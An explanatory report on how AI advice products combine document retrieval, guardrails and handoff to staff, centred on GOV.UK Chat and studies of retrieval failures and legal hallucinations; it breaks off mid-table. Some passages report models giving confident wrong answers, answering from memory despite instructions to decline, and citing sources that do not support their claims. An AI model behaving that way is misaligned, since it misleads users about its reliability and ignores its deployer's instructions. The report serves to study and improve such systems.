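# How AI advice products combine document retrieval, guardrails and handoff to staff, and where the design fails

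## The parts of the design and the path of a question through them

Many products that give advice in law, health, government and customer service share one design. A user types a question in ordinary language. The product finds relevant passages in a collection of documents, and a language model writes an answer from them. Separate checks screen the user's input and the model's output, and some questions go to staff. The deployer is the organisation that offers the product to users and is responsible for it. It may be a government department, a hospital or an airline, and it usually rents the language model from another company and builds the rest of the product around it.

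### Why a language model needs anything around it

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. In pretraining, developers adjust billions of numbers inside the program, called parameters, until its predictions fit a large body of text. In post-training, they adjust the parameters again so that the program follows instructions and answers questions usefully. The parameters then stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. A model that finished training in spring therefore has no information about a benefit rate that changed in autumn, and it has no source page to cite for anything else it states.

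The best-known fault of these models is hallucination, which means presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact. Researchers define it differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a plausible falsehood, but notes that another common definition is a statement with no basis in the training data or in the prompt (the text that the model receives). If a web page gives last year's childcare allowance and the model repeats it accurately, the answer is false but has a basis in the text. Groundedness is the degree to which the retrieved text supports an answer's statements, whether or not that text is right.

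Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to both pretraining and post-training. A model learns spelling almost perfectly because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern helps it pick a person's birthday from 365 possible dates. Their proof shows that a model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when telling valid statements from invalid ones. For facts without a pattern, this implies that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Post-training could in principle teach the model to reply "I don't know" instead. But nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave that reply no credit, so on those tests a guess could raise a model's score but not lower it.

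*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), in a short review of causes, adds that human raters, whose judgements steer post-training, tend to prefer answers that agree with them. It also cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. This limit matters less for a product, which can decline to answer some questions and still be useful. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct output as hallucination, whereas Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be useless.

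Users cannot reliably identify wrong answers by checking whether the AI hedges. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but the wording was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. It scored 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation.

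### What each part adds

Retrieval supplies current, approved text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name and used a searchable copy of Wikipedia as its knowledge base, the collection of documents from which a product may retrieve. Lewis and colleagues split this copy into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A chunk is a section of a document that the system stores and retrieves as one unit. Their retriever, the component that picks the chunks most relevant to a question, turned the question and every chunk into lists of numbers and chose the chunks whose numbers best matched the question's. The language model then wrote an answer from the question and the chosen chunks.

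Human judges compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, with one question in each pair written using retrieval and the other without it. They found the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other version more factual in 7.1%. The team also showed that replacing the Wikipedia index updated the system's knowledge without retraining. This probably matters more to a deployer, since a change to a page can appear in answers the same day.

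In the same experiments, when no retrieved chunk contained the correct answer, the system still produced it 11.8% of the time on one standard set of questions. Lewis and colleagues count this as an advantage, and for a quiz it is. But it should worry anyone who promises answers from approved documents only, because it means the model also draws on what it learned in training, which can be wrong. Kalai and colleagues add that training that rewarded guessing can still lead a model to guess when the search finds nothing conclusive. Retrieval reduces hallucination but doesn't end it, so there is good reason to distrust vendors' "hallucination-free" labels.

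A guardrail is a separate check, by rule or by model, that can block or change an unsuitable question or answer. Websites already had moderation tools for users' posts, but Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued in *Llama Guard* that these tools suited conversations badly because they applied a fixed policy and did not distinguish the user's words from the system's. Llama Guard is a fairly small language model trained on 13,997 labelled questions and answers. It receives a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to classify either the user's messages or the system's. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories violated. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the system suggests stealing one from a zoo, so the two messages need separate verdicts. Because the categories are supplied with each request, a deployer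 can use its own without retraining the model.

Two numbers describe how well any such check works. Sensitivity is the share of truly dangerous or wrong cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless or correct cases that it lets through. A deployer can always raise sensitivity by blocking more, but this lowers specificity. Neither number means much until someone defines what counts as a dangerous case. Llama Guard's six categories cover violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and crime, so an answer that gives the wrong deadline for a benefits appeal counts as safe under all of them.

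Deferral is the system's decision to pass a question to a person rather than answer it alone. It covers the remaining questions: those that the documents do not settle, those that depend on one person's file, and those where a mistake would do too much harm. Handoff is the transfer that follows, including what the person receives and how long the user waits. The idea of deferral is decades older than language models. In machine classification, where a program sorts cases into categories, a "reject option" lets the program leave a doubtful case unsorted so that a human can look at it.

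The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests of language models has the same logic. They would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9 a mistake costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure expects to lose a point by answering and should decline. A deployer can read the penalty as the harm of wrong advice and the zero as the outcome of sending the question to staff, though staff time is not free either. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions that the system answers without a person. The arithmetic is easy. The hard part is p, since the wording of an answer barely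 reveals it, although the review in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

### One question through GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built GOV.UK Chat to answer questions from the guidance on the government's website. Its workings are unusually public because DSIT described them in a transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat* (7 October 2025), and GDS described them in an engineering post, *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (May 2026). Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), public bodies complete transparency records for algorithmic tools that influence decisions about people or deal directly with the public. In GDS's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), the sample user has just had a baby and asks what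 help is available. A good answer has to combine material from the tax authority and the benefits and education departments.

Software first checks her question for text shaped like a phone number, an email address or a payment card number. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells her so. This is the simplest kind of guardrail, a rule that doesn't use a model. It is predictable and needs little computation, but it misses anything without a fixed shape, such as her name or her baby's diagnosis. DSIT acknowledges that some personal data will get past, and expects the check on the finished answer to "very likely" catch it. That would keep the data out of the answer, but the model would already have processed it. GDS's privacy notice, *GOV.UK Chat*, discloses this.

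Another check looks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the system into producing output outside its intended use. The language model reads the question in a separate call and returns a pass or a fail, according to the developers' page *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*.

Question routing sorts questions by what the user wants. The language model chooses from a fixed set of responses, with separate ones for greetings, requests for advice and questions that government guidance can answer. If the question is ambiguous, the system can ask the user to clarify. GDS added this feature after its web pilot, according to its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Without such a feature, models handle incomplete questions poorly. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models attempted 471 answers to such questions, and only 27 of the answers first stated an assumption or noted the gap. The route for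 advice is unusual for a product of this kind. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced at the launch that GOV.UK Chat "does not attempt to provide advice". The new mother gets an answer if she asks what support exists, but if she asks whether she should give up work to claim it, the system is meant to offer "a constructive way forward" without answering, and no member of staff picks the question up.

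Her question about support then goes to the search. A second kind of model, an embedding model, turns it into a list of numbers, and the system looks for chunks with similar numbers. A chunk is usually a heading and the text under it, according to the developers' glossary in *govuk-chat*. DSIT puts the knowledge base at roughly 700,000 chunks from about 100,000 pages, or about seven chunks per page. The record also gives 700,000 as the number of GOV.UK pages before filtering. GDS removes whole documents that are likely to contain personal data or are poorly suited to a chatbot, which leaves about one page in seven. After the search, GDS re-ranks the results with weights for different types of document, so that current guidance ranks higher. The search does not cover other departments' online services or anything the user has told those departments, so the system cannot check whether this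 mother has already claimed.

To draft an answer, the language model receives the chosen chunks with their headings and page descriptions, and an instruction to answer only from GOV.UK guidance. DSIT describes asking the model to ignore its training data, but asking does not guarantee that it will. The system behind the 11.8% result from 2020 answered from memory when its documents lacked the answer, though it had no such instruction. If the guidance covers only part of a question, GDS has the system give a partial answer.

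Before the user sees the draft, a further model call checks it against a list of rules and returns either a clean result or the numbers of the rules it has broken. GDS added this step in 2024, after testers deliberately provoked bad answers that the developers did not believe better instructions could prevent. The decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), compares one call per rule, a single call for all rules, and a specially trained model. The team chose the single call because it was faster and cheaper and had tested well. They accepted that a long combined instruction is harder to inspect and might fail because of its complexity. They also worried that false alarms would withhold good answers.

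The model that checks the draft is apparently the same one that wrote it, under different instructions. DSIT writes that the draft passes through "another LLM" (large language model), but the record lists only one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The checker may therefore misunderstand the same things as the drafting model. The published examples of its rules cover personal data, illegal advice, political rhetoric and tone. None of them involves comparing each statement with the retrieved pages, though the full list is private. GDS does measure groundedness, but it does so in testing, using a model judge, which is a language model that grades another system's answers.

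The mother then sees her answer, with links to the pages it is based on. In the pilots, answers took 10.7 seconds on average. Users liked seeing the first words before the rest was ready, but GDS says that showing answers this way would mean redesigning some of the guardrails. A check that needs the whole answer can't run until the answer is complete.

Some of this has probably changed since the record appeared. The engineering post is newer, but it describes the version that GDS tested in 2025, so a feature that appears only there may have been left out of the record rather than added later.

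| Detail | Record, October 2025 | Later information |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Still from Anthropic; the engineering post gives no version |
| Pages of guidance | About 100,000 | 80,000 in the launch announcement |
| Ranking of search results | Similarity of meaning | Similarity plus weights for document type |
| Ambiguous questions | Sorting into set categories | The system can ask for clarification |
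| Users | Up to 2,000 testers for four weeks | Everyone with the GOV.UK app |

The model matters most because the same one routes questions, drafts answers and checks them, so a new model can change the behaviour of all three steps at once. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4 as retired from Anthropic's own service on 15 June 2026. GOV.UK Chat gets its models through Amazon, where the retirement date may differ, but it has probably replaced the model by now.

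### Three places for a person

The "Human review" entry in DSIT's transparency record describes checking by the user rather than by staff. The user can see which pages informed the answer, and the product encourages them to check those pages. The terms of use, GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), make this a duty: "You are responsible for checking the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers." GOV.UK Chat therefore has retrieval and several guardrails, but no deferral to staff. The term "human in the loop" is loose enough to cover this arrangement and two others that protect the user in quite different ways.

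Under review before release, a member of staff approves each answer before anyone uses it. A wrong answer gets out only if the reviewer misses the model's error. Every question takes staff time, so the arrangement suits products whose users are advisers, such as Caddy, an assistant for Citizens Advice staff in Britain.

With deferral, staff see only the questions that the system passes to them. This is far cheaper, but the protection depends on the system deferring the right questions, because any wrong answer it gives reaches the user without a human having seen it. A deployer who claims this protection should be able to state its coverage and what share of the wrong answers went to staff instead of users. GDS reported in March 2026 that the system answered 88% of in-scope questions. The other 12% went unanswered and were not passed to an adviser.

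A user who must verify an answer is in the weakest position of the three. Users do know their own circumstances, a link makes a single claim quick to check, and GDS found that people appreciated the links. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (GDS, 2026) describes opening screens that repeat the advice to check sources. But people use the product to avoid reading the pages, and the tone of a wrong answer is unlikely to prompt them to read them. A user who opens the links can find a statement that the page contradicts, but not an entitlement described on a page that the retriever missed. GDS put accuracy at 90% in its latest tests and says that the inaccurate answers often dealt with only some aspects of the question, which is the kind of error that even a careful user is least able to notice.

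GDS staff review conversation logs, and automated monitoring flags possible problems for them. This improves later answers, but it is not a handoff because it comes too late to change the answer the user received. A separate telephone helpline is not a handoff either. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reports officials' assurance that the new chatbot does not replace helplines or officers. Helplines are useful, but users must first realise that the chatbot's answer was not good enough, and they may well have to start again from the beginning when they call.

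GDS has wanted to add handoff to staff for some time. In December 2025 it said it was exploring transfers to departments' customer support, and in March 2026 it reported that some pilot users had asked for an adviser with access to their personal information, which it did not offer. It hopes eventually to connect users to advisers within the same chat. The comments under the December announcement show some of the demand. People asked for help with a tax return, a lost login and cancelling a visa application, and GDS staff replied to many of them by hand, often with a link to the right contact page.

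## Preparing the documents and finding the right passage

Most of the work of retrieval happens before a user asks anything, when the deployer chooses the documents, splits them into chunks and builds a searchable index. A mistake in any of these steps, or in the search itself, can give the model the wrong text, and a model that follows its instructions will then base its answer on that text.

### Choosing the sources

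A larger collection covers more questions but includes worse material. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, measured this trade-off for cancer information in Japan. They built six chatbots, three on OpenAI's GPT-4 and three on its GPT-3.5. For each model, one chatbot used the National Cancer Center's information website, one used the top ten results of a Google search, and one had no source. Each chatbot received the same 62 questions in Japanese, with an instruction to admit when it did not know. The Center's website covered 31 of the questions. The other 31 came from a public question-and-answer site and dealt with topics the Center's website left out.

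A clinician classified every response and consulted a more senior physician about doubtful ones. A response counted as a hallucination if it contained invented names, incorrect information or claims without evidence that risked medical harm.

| Source and model | Questions answered, of 62 | Answers with a hallucination | Share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center's website, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
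| Center's website, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 7% |
| Google, GPT-4 | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 50 | 14 | 28% |
| None, GPT-4 | 62 | 23 | 37% |
| None, GPT-3.5 | 62 | 25 | 40% |

The published rates look better for web search because they divide by all the questions asked, including those the chatbot declined. The GPT-4 chatbot with Google has a rate of 13% by that measure, and 27% when only the questions it answered are counted. The 27% is more relevant to a user who has just received an answer.

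The two chatbots that used the Center's website declined all 31 questions that the site did not cover, as a deployer would want. But the GPT-4 version also declined 9 of the 31 that the site did cover. Nishisako and colleagues suspect faults in the search or in the way they structured the database. The GPT-3.5 version answered 30 of the 31 using the same database, so GPT-4's greater tendency to decline probably explains some of the 9, though GPT-3.5 may have filled some gaps from its training data. The GPT-4 version had no hallucinations in its 22 answers, but with so few answers, a true hallucination rate as high as 13% could still produce none by chance.

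Both models are now old, and newer ones may strike a better balance. The problem with the web results is less likely to go away, because a better model will not make the sources more reliable. The results included treatments that Japanese regulators had not approved and sites with exaggerated claims.

### Splitting documents into chunks

Small chunks are easier to match to narrow questions but may leave out explanatory context, while large chunks keep that context but mix several topics, which weakens the match. In *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, Bennani and Moslonka (2026) tested several ways of splitting text, with chunks of 50 to 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Chunks that kept sentences whole did better than those cut at a fixed length. Repeating 20% of the text between neighbouring chunks, a common precaution, brought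 no measurable gain and made the index a quarter larger. Bennani and Moslonka suggest chunks of 150 to 300 tokens, but they tested one small model on questions about Wikipedia and advise checking the results on legal or technical documents.

Legal text seems to need different treatment because its meaning depends on numbering and cross-references. *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026) found that search in Germany's civil code worked best when the chunks followed the code's own sections and subsections. *StrucChunk* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks about detention under section 167(2)(a) of India's Code of Criminal Procedure. A 512-token limit has cut the section in two, so the chunk with the answer begins "(a) where he is accused" and has no section number. Vector search left this chunk out of the top five results, and keyword search ranked it seventh. When the software added the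 act, chapter and section to the start of the chunk and combined the two kinds of search, the chunk ranked first. Even with these changes, the system's top five results did not include the right chunk for 98 of 501 questions.

Ordinary prose has the same problem. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The search misses the chunk with the answer, which refers only to "the country".

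### Searching by meaning and by keyword

The list of numbers that an embedding model makes for each chunk and question is a vector, usually hundreds or thousands of numbers long. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

Here q · c means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding up the results, and |q| and |c| are the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It measures only how similar the two texts are as the embedding model represents them, so a chunk can score high and still be false, outdated or irrelevant to the user.

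Keyword search compares the words themselves. Its standard formula, BM25, gives a chunk a higher score for containing the question's words, especially rare ones. Keyword search works well for section numbers, form names and drug names, while vector search works better when a user writes "sacked" and the guidance uses "dismissed". Many products run both, which engineers call hybrid search.

Vector search also has a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many numbers d a vector needs if some question is to be able to bring up any possible set of k documents out of n. They require every document in the set to outscore every other document by at least 2γ, and prove that

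d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. For a million documents, sets of ten and a gap of 0.2, d must be at least 52. For sets of 100 it must be at least 425. These are minimums, and real requirements are higher. For pairs drawn from 100 documents the formula gives 4, but when the team adjusted the vectors directly to fit the test, they still needed more than 18. Embedding models commonly use about a thousand numbers, so the limit probably matters little for a question about one topic. It is more of a concern for questions that combine topics which the documents treat separately.

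### A rule without its exception

Suppose a council publishes guidance on a heating grant, and a user asks, "I rent my flat from the council. Can I get the heating grant?" We can use invented vectors of three numbers to show what can go wrong. The question's vector is (4, 3, 0), and every vector in the example has length 5.

| Chunk | Vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "2. Tenants can get the heating grant if they pay their own heating bills." | (3, 4, 0) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
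| "The heating grant is £300 a year." | (5, 0, 0) | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| "How to apply for the heating grant" | (4, 0, 3) | 16/25 = 0.64 |
| "Paragraph 2 does not apply where the landlord is a public authority." | (0, 3, 4) | 9/25 = 0.36 |

If the product passes three chunks to the model, the exception is not among them. The council tenant then gets the answer that the grant is available to tenants who pay their own bills. This answer is wrong, but a groundedness check would pass it because the retrieved text fully supports it. Keyword search would not help much either, since the exception mentions neither the grant nor the council.

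Recall at k is the share of the relevant chunks that appear among the first k results. Two chunks are relevant here, the rule and its exception, so recall at 3 is one half and recall at 4 is 1. In a real collection, hundreds of other chunks about heating might rank between them. Some studies instead report a hit rate, which counts a search as successful if at least one relevant chunk appears. By that measure, this search succeeds at 3 even though it has found only one of the two chunks, so a claim about retrieval accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

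Statutes contain many such pairs. *LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026), a system for questions about Bangladesh's labour law, uses the act's own markers to put every proviso (a clause that qualifies a rule) in its own chunk and record which rule it belongs to. After the search, it follows these links and fetches the proviso even if its similarity score is low. This depends on regular markers, which an act has but a web page of guidance may not. A simpler method, described in *Development of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Virtual Assistant for Enhanced Information Discovery* (2026), searches small chunks but gives the model the larger section around each match. This would work for the heating grant if the exception were in the same section as the rule.

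Anthropic's contextual retrieval adds the missing information to each chunk before indexing it. A language model reads the whole document and writes 50 to 100 tokens that place the chunk in context. The exception might then begin with a note that it concerns council tenants and the heating grant. *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, this cut failures to find the right text in the top 20 results by 35% with vector search, by 49% with keyword search added, and by 67% with re-ranking as well.

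Jalocha and Michelsen then tried the method on Danish and Polish legal texts, using questions whose answers make sense only after following a cross-reference. The method's best recall at 10 was 55% in Danish and 59% in Polish. About a fifth of the questions they checked by hand were flawed, so the exact figures are uncertain. They attribute most of the remaining failures to the model that writes the added context, not to the search.

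### Re-ranking and fusion

The first search has to be fast, so it compares vectors that the embedding model made separately for the question and each chunk. A re-ranker is a slower model that reads the question and a chunk together and scores how well they match. Scoring a whole collection this way would take too long, so the re-ranker usually reorders only the top results. It can move a relevant chunk up from tenth place, but it can't add one that the search missed.

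Retrieval fusion is meant to bring in more candidates. A language model rewords the question, the software searches again, and a formula called reciprocal rank fusion merges the two lists of results. A chunk at rank r in a list receives 1/(c + r) points, where c is a constant, and its final score is the sum of its points from both lists. A chunk that ranks fairly high in both lists can therefore score higher than one that ranks first in only one.

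In *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion*, Medrano, Verma and Chhabra (2026) tested this at the computer maker Dell with 115 artificial support questions, each generated from a known article. The comparison system already used hybrid search and a re-ranker. Fusion added one rewording of each question, and they tried three instructions for writing it. The share of questions with the right article in the top ten fell from 51% to 48% with one instruction, and from 50% to 46% and 44% with the others. Writing the rewording took 0.9 seconds on average, and retrieval took about a fifth longer.

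The paper concludes that fusion raised recall, but that re-ranking and the cut to ten results cancelled the gain. The evidence for this explanation is limited. The tables show that fusion widened the pool to between 13 and 15 distinct sources, but they give no recall figure for that pool, so they don't show that recall rose. The declines were also small, at four to seven questions out of 115. In addition, the product passes three chunks to its language model rather than ten. With three chunks, fusion did slightly better, with the right article present for up to 41% of questions against 37%, though the difference was not statistically significant.

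The study by Medrano and colleagues shows only that adding one rewording of the query to a good hybrid search increased delay without reliable benefit, though it occasionally helped when the original wording had missed the article altogether. *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization* (Muhetaer, Yusupu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a collection of doctor–patient dialogues. Re-ranking alone gave the best balance of accuracy and speed, while fusion followed by re-ranking brought in noise. A deployer should probably add a re-ranker first, and add fusion only if tests on the product's own questions show that it helps.

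### How much text to pass on

Passing more chunks to the model makes it more likely that the exception is among them, but also adds irrelevant text. Bennani and Moslonka told their model to reply "NONE" if the text was insufficient. It did so for about 30% of questions when it received 500 tokens and for about 11% when it received 10,000. The quality of its answers, measured by similarity to a reference answer, held steady up to about 2,500 tokens and was 4–5% lower at 10,000. Exact matches with the reference answer peaked at around 2,500. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists one likely cause, that models attend more to the beginning and end of a long text than to its middle. The length at which quality starts to fall differs between models, so a deployer has to find it by testing and should test again after changing the model.

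### Whether the text is enough to answer

Retrieved text can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines text as sufficient if it supports a definitive, plausible answer to the question. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient. If the question is ambiguous, the text must both clear up the ambiguity and supply the answer. A product can check for sufficiency while the user waits, because the check does not require knowing the correct answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

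Ideally, a model would decline to answer when the retrieved text is insufficient, but Joren and colleagues found that retrieval made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%, and GPT-4o's only from 34% to 31%. Many of the additional answers were correct, but when the text was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

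Models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the retrieved text was insufficient, so blocking all of those answers would discard many correct ones. Some questions needed only a yes or no, and for others the model supplied the missing fact from memory. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's rating of its own confidence, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10%. This approach makes sense for general knowledge, but a product that promises answers from approved documents has more reason to block, because an answer from memory doesn't come from those documents even when it is correct.

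The check can also pass text that contains a wrong answer, because the definition of sufficient text deliberately leaves out whether the answer is correct. An outdated page can therefore pass. So can the heating rule without its exception, because nothing in the retrieved text shows that anything is missing.

### Reading the failures in the logs

To diagnose a wrong answer, a deployer needs the conversation and a log of the search query the software used, every chunk it found with its rank and score, the chunks it passed to the model, and the version of each page.

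If no document covers the question, the log may show an empty result or only low scores. Many systems return the nearest chunks however distant they are, so retrieved sources are little evidence that the documents contain the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial products on 18 questions that their documents did not answer, asking each question three times. CustomGPT.ai's product answered anyway in 17% of trials, OpenAI's in 22% and Google's in 98%, although the OpenAI and Google products were explicitly instructed to decline. Google's product was correct in 33 of its 53 attempts, but the answers were public facts that a model could have learned in training, which would not help with a company's private rules. Do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai, and the gap between 17% and 22% amounts to one question, but Google's rate is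 too much higher to be due to chance. On questions that the documents did cover, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers still cited sources.

An outdated page is harder to spot, because the log shows high similarity, a clear source and a faithful summary, just as it would for a good answer. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a rule changes from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions are almost equally similar to the question. Only the stored version or date reveals the error. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy. Supplying the old text overturned 30% of the correct answers that a Llama model had given without retrieval and 37% of a Qwen model's. Adding an instruction to follow the document, which advice products depend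 on, raised the figures to 66% and 75%. Adding dates helped only modestly, but stating when the old rule stopped applying made the larger models switch to the correct answer almost every time. A deployer should therefore remove superseded pages, or mark them with an end date in plain words if users need them for past events.

A page may also be current and accurate but apply to another country, product or group of people. In the log, either the chunk's labels do not match the user's situation or the system never obtained the details of that situation. The unapproved cancer treatments in the Japanese web results are one example. Dell's system prevents this error by filtering by product before it searches, as long as staff have labelled the articles correctly and the software has identified the right product. For public services, the equivalent labels would be the nation or region, the dates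 and the group that a rule covers.

When two documents conflict, the model receives chunks with different figures or instructions for the same thing, and its answer may change from one attempt to the next. Medrano and colleagues saw that rewording questions brought in partly conflicting guidance from neighbouring articles. The model has no sound basis for choosing between conflicting sources, so the deployer has to decide in advance which source takes precedence and have the page owners correct the other.

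A vague question tends to retrieve chunks from unrelated topics with similar scores. At Dell, short and underspecified questions often failed to retrieve the right article, even with a strong hybrid search. Rewording the question can help with vocabulary, but it cannot supply facts the user left out. If someone asks "How long do I have to appeal?" without naming the decision, the product should ask which one.

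Finally, the right chunk may exist but rank too low. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, a user asks which of two defendants received the longer sentence. The search found the chunk showing that one of them got eight years, but the re-ranker placed it below the cut-off, and the model named the other defendant, who got four. Staff can spot this error by comparing logged results from before and after re-ranking, provided they know which passage is correct. They can use test questions with known correct passages, or look up the right passage after a complaint.

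Leung and colleagues automated this kind of comparison with a procedure that works backwards from the answer. If the model received enough of the correct chunks, the fault lies in writing the answer. If the search found them but the re-ranker dropped them, the fault lies in re-ranking. Otherwise, it lies in splitting if the chunks lack the question's key concepts, and in search if they don't. Of 832 wrong answers in their test system, the procedure attributed 239 to splitting, 262 to search, 59 to re-ranking and 272 to writing. These counts are approximate, because the procedure agreed with human annotators on the stage only 58% of the time. The annotators blamed search more often than the procedure did.

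It was still good enough to guide repairs. The team switched from fixed-length chunks to chunks that followed sentence boundaries, and retrieved and passed on more of them. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. Errors from splitting, search and re-ranking all fell by about half or more, but errors in writing the answer did not, and they made up 54% of the remaining errors.

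## Keeping the answer to what the documents say

Even when the search finds the right text, the model can write something that the text does not support. Most of the errors that remained after Leung and colleagues' repairs were of this kind. Deployers usually respond by making the model cite its sources, and some also check each answer against the retrieved text before the user sees it. Both measures help, but an answer can cite a real source, pass the check and still be wrong.

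### Four outcomes with a working link

Suppose that the heating grant rose this year from £250 to £300, and a user asks how much it is.

| Answer and link | What the linked page gives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| £300, linked to this year's rates | £300 | Correct and supported |
| £300, linked to "How to apply" | No amount | Correct but unsupported |
| £250, linked to last year's rates | £250 | Supported by a source that no longer applies |
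| £500, linked to this year's rates | £300 | False |

All four links open a real official page about the grant. A user who clicks can discover the problem in the second and fourth rows, but in the third row the page confirms the wrong answer. The second row is a problem even though the amount is right, because the user cannot verify it.

In legal work, AI hallucinations often involve citing a real authority for a point it does not support. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which include this error. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for evaluating the relation between each claim and its authority, which depends on the jurisdiction, the date and the standing of the source as well as on the wording.

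An AI answer can depart from the retrieved text in two main ways, by contradicting it or by adding something it does not contain. RAGTruth, a widely used collection of AI answers with human labels, divides each kind of error into evident and subtle cases, according to *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026). Additions are often plausible. In an example from *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025), a student asks which documents are needed to study abroad, the source lists two, and the answer adds a third.

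Reducing a model's refusals can lead it to add more unsupported material. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar whose model, Gemma 4, too often declined to answer. After the model received a new instruction, an automatic checker attributed 7 failures to refusal, down from 27, but unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55.

### The Stanford study of legal research products

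The best-known test of vendors' claims about citations comes from American law. In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Neither company published evidence. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three of the companies' products in spring 2024. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large collections of cases and statutes, while Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI searches only guidance written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, the team put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no documents to search and was instructed to cite case law and avoid hedging.

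The researchers registered their 202 questions publicly before the test, so they could not later select the ones the products got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or recent changes in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 rested on a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach a solar panel.

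Magesh and colleagues count a response as a hallucination if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support the claim. They call the second fault misgrounding. For example, a response is misgrounded if it correctly states that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The same response with no citation would be incomplete rather than a hallucination, because it makes no false claim about a source. Refusals also count as incomplete. A response is accurate if it is correct and properly supported, even if it answers only part of the question.

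Magesh and colleagues define groundedness more strictly than is usual in computer science. If the search returns a case from the wrong state and the model summarises it faithfully, the answer is grounded by the usual definition but misgrounded by theirs.

Three people with legal expertise graded the responses by hand. A fourth, using only the written criteria, regraded a sample of 48 and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

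| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | Over 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
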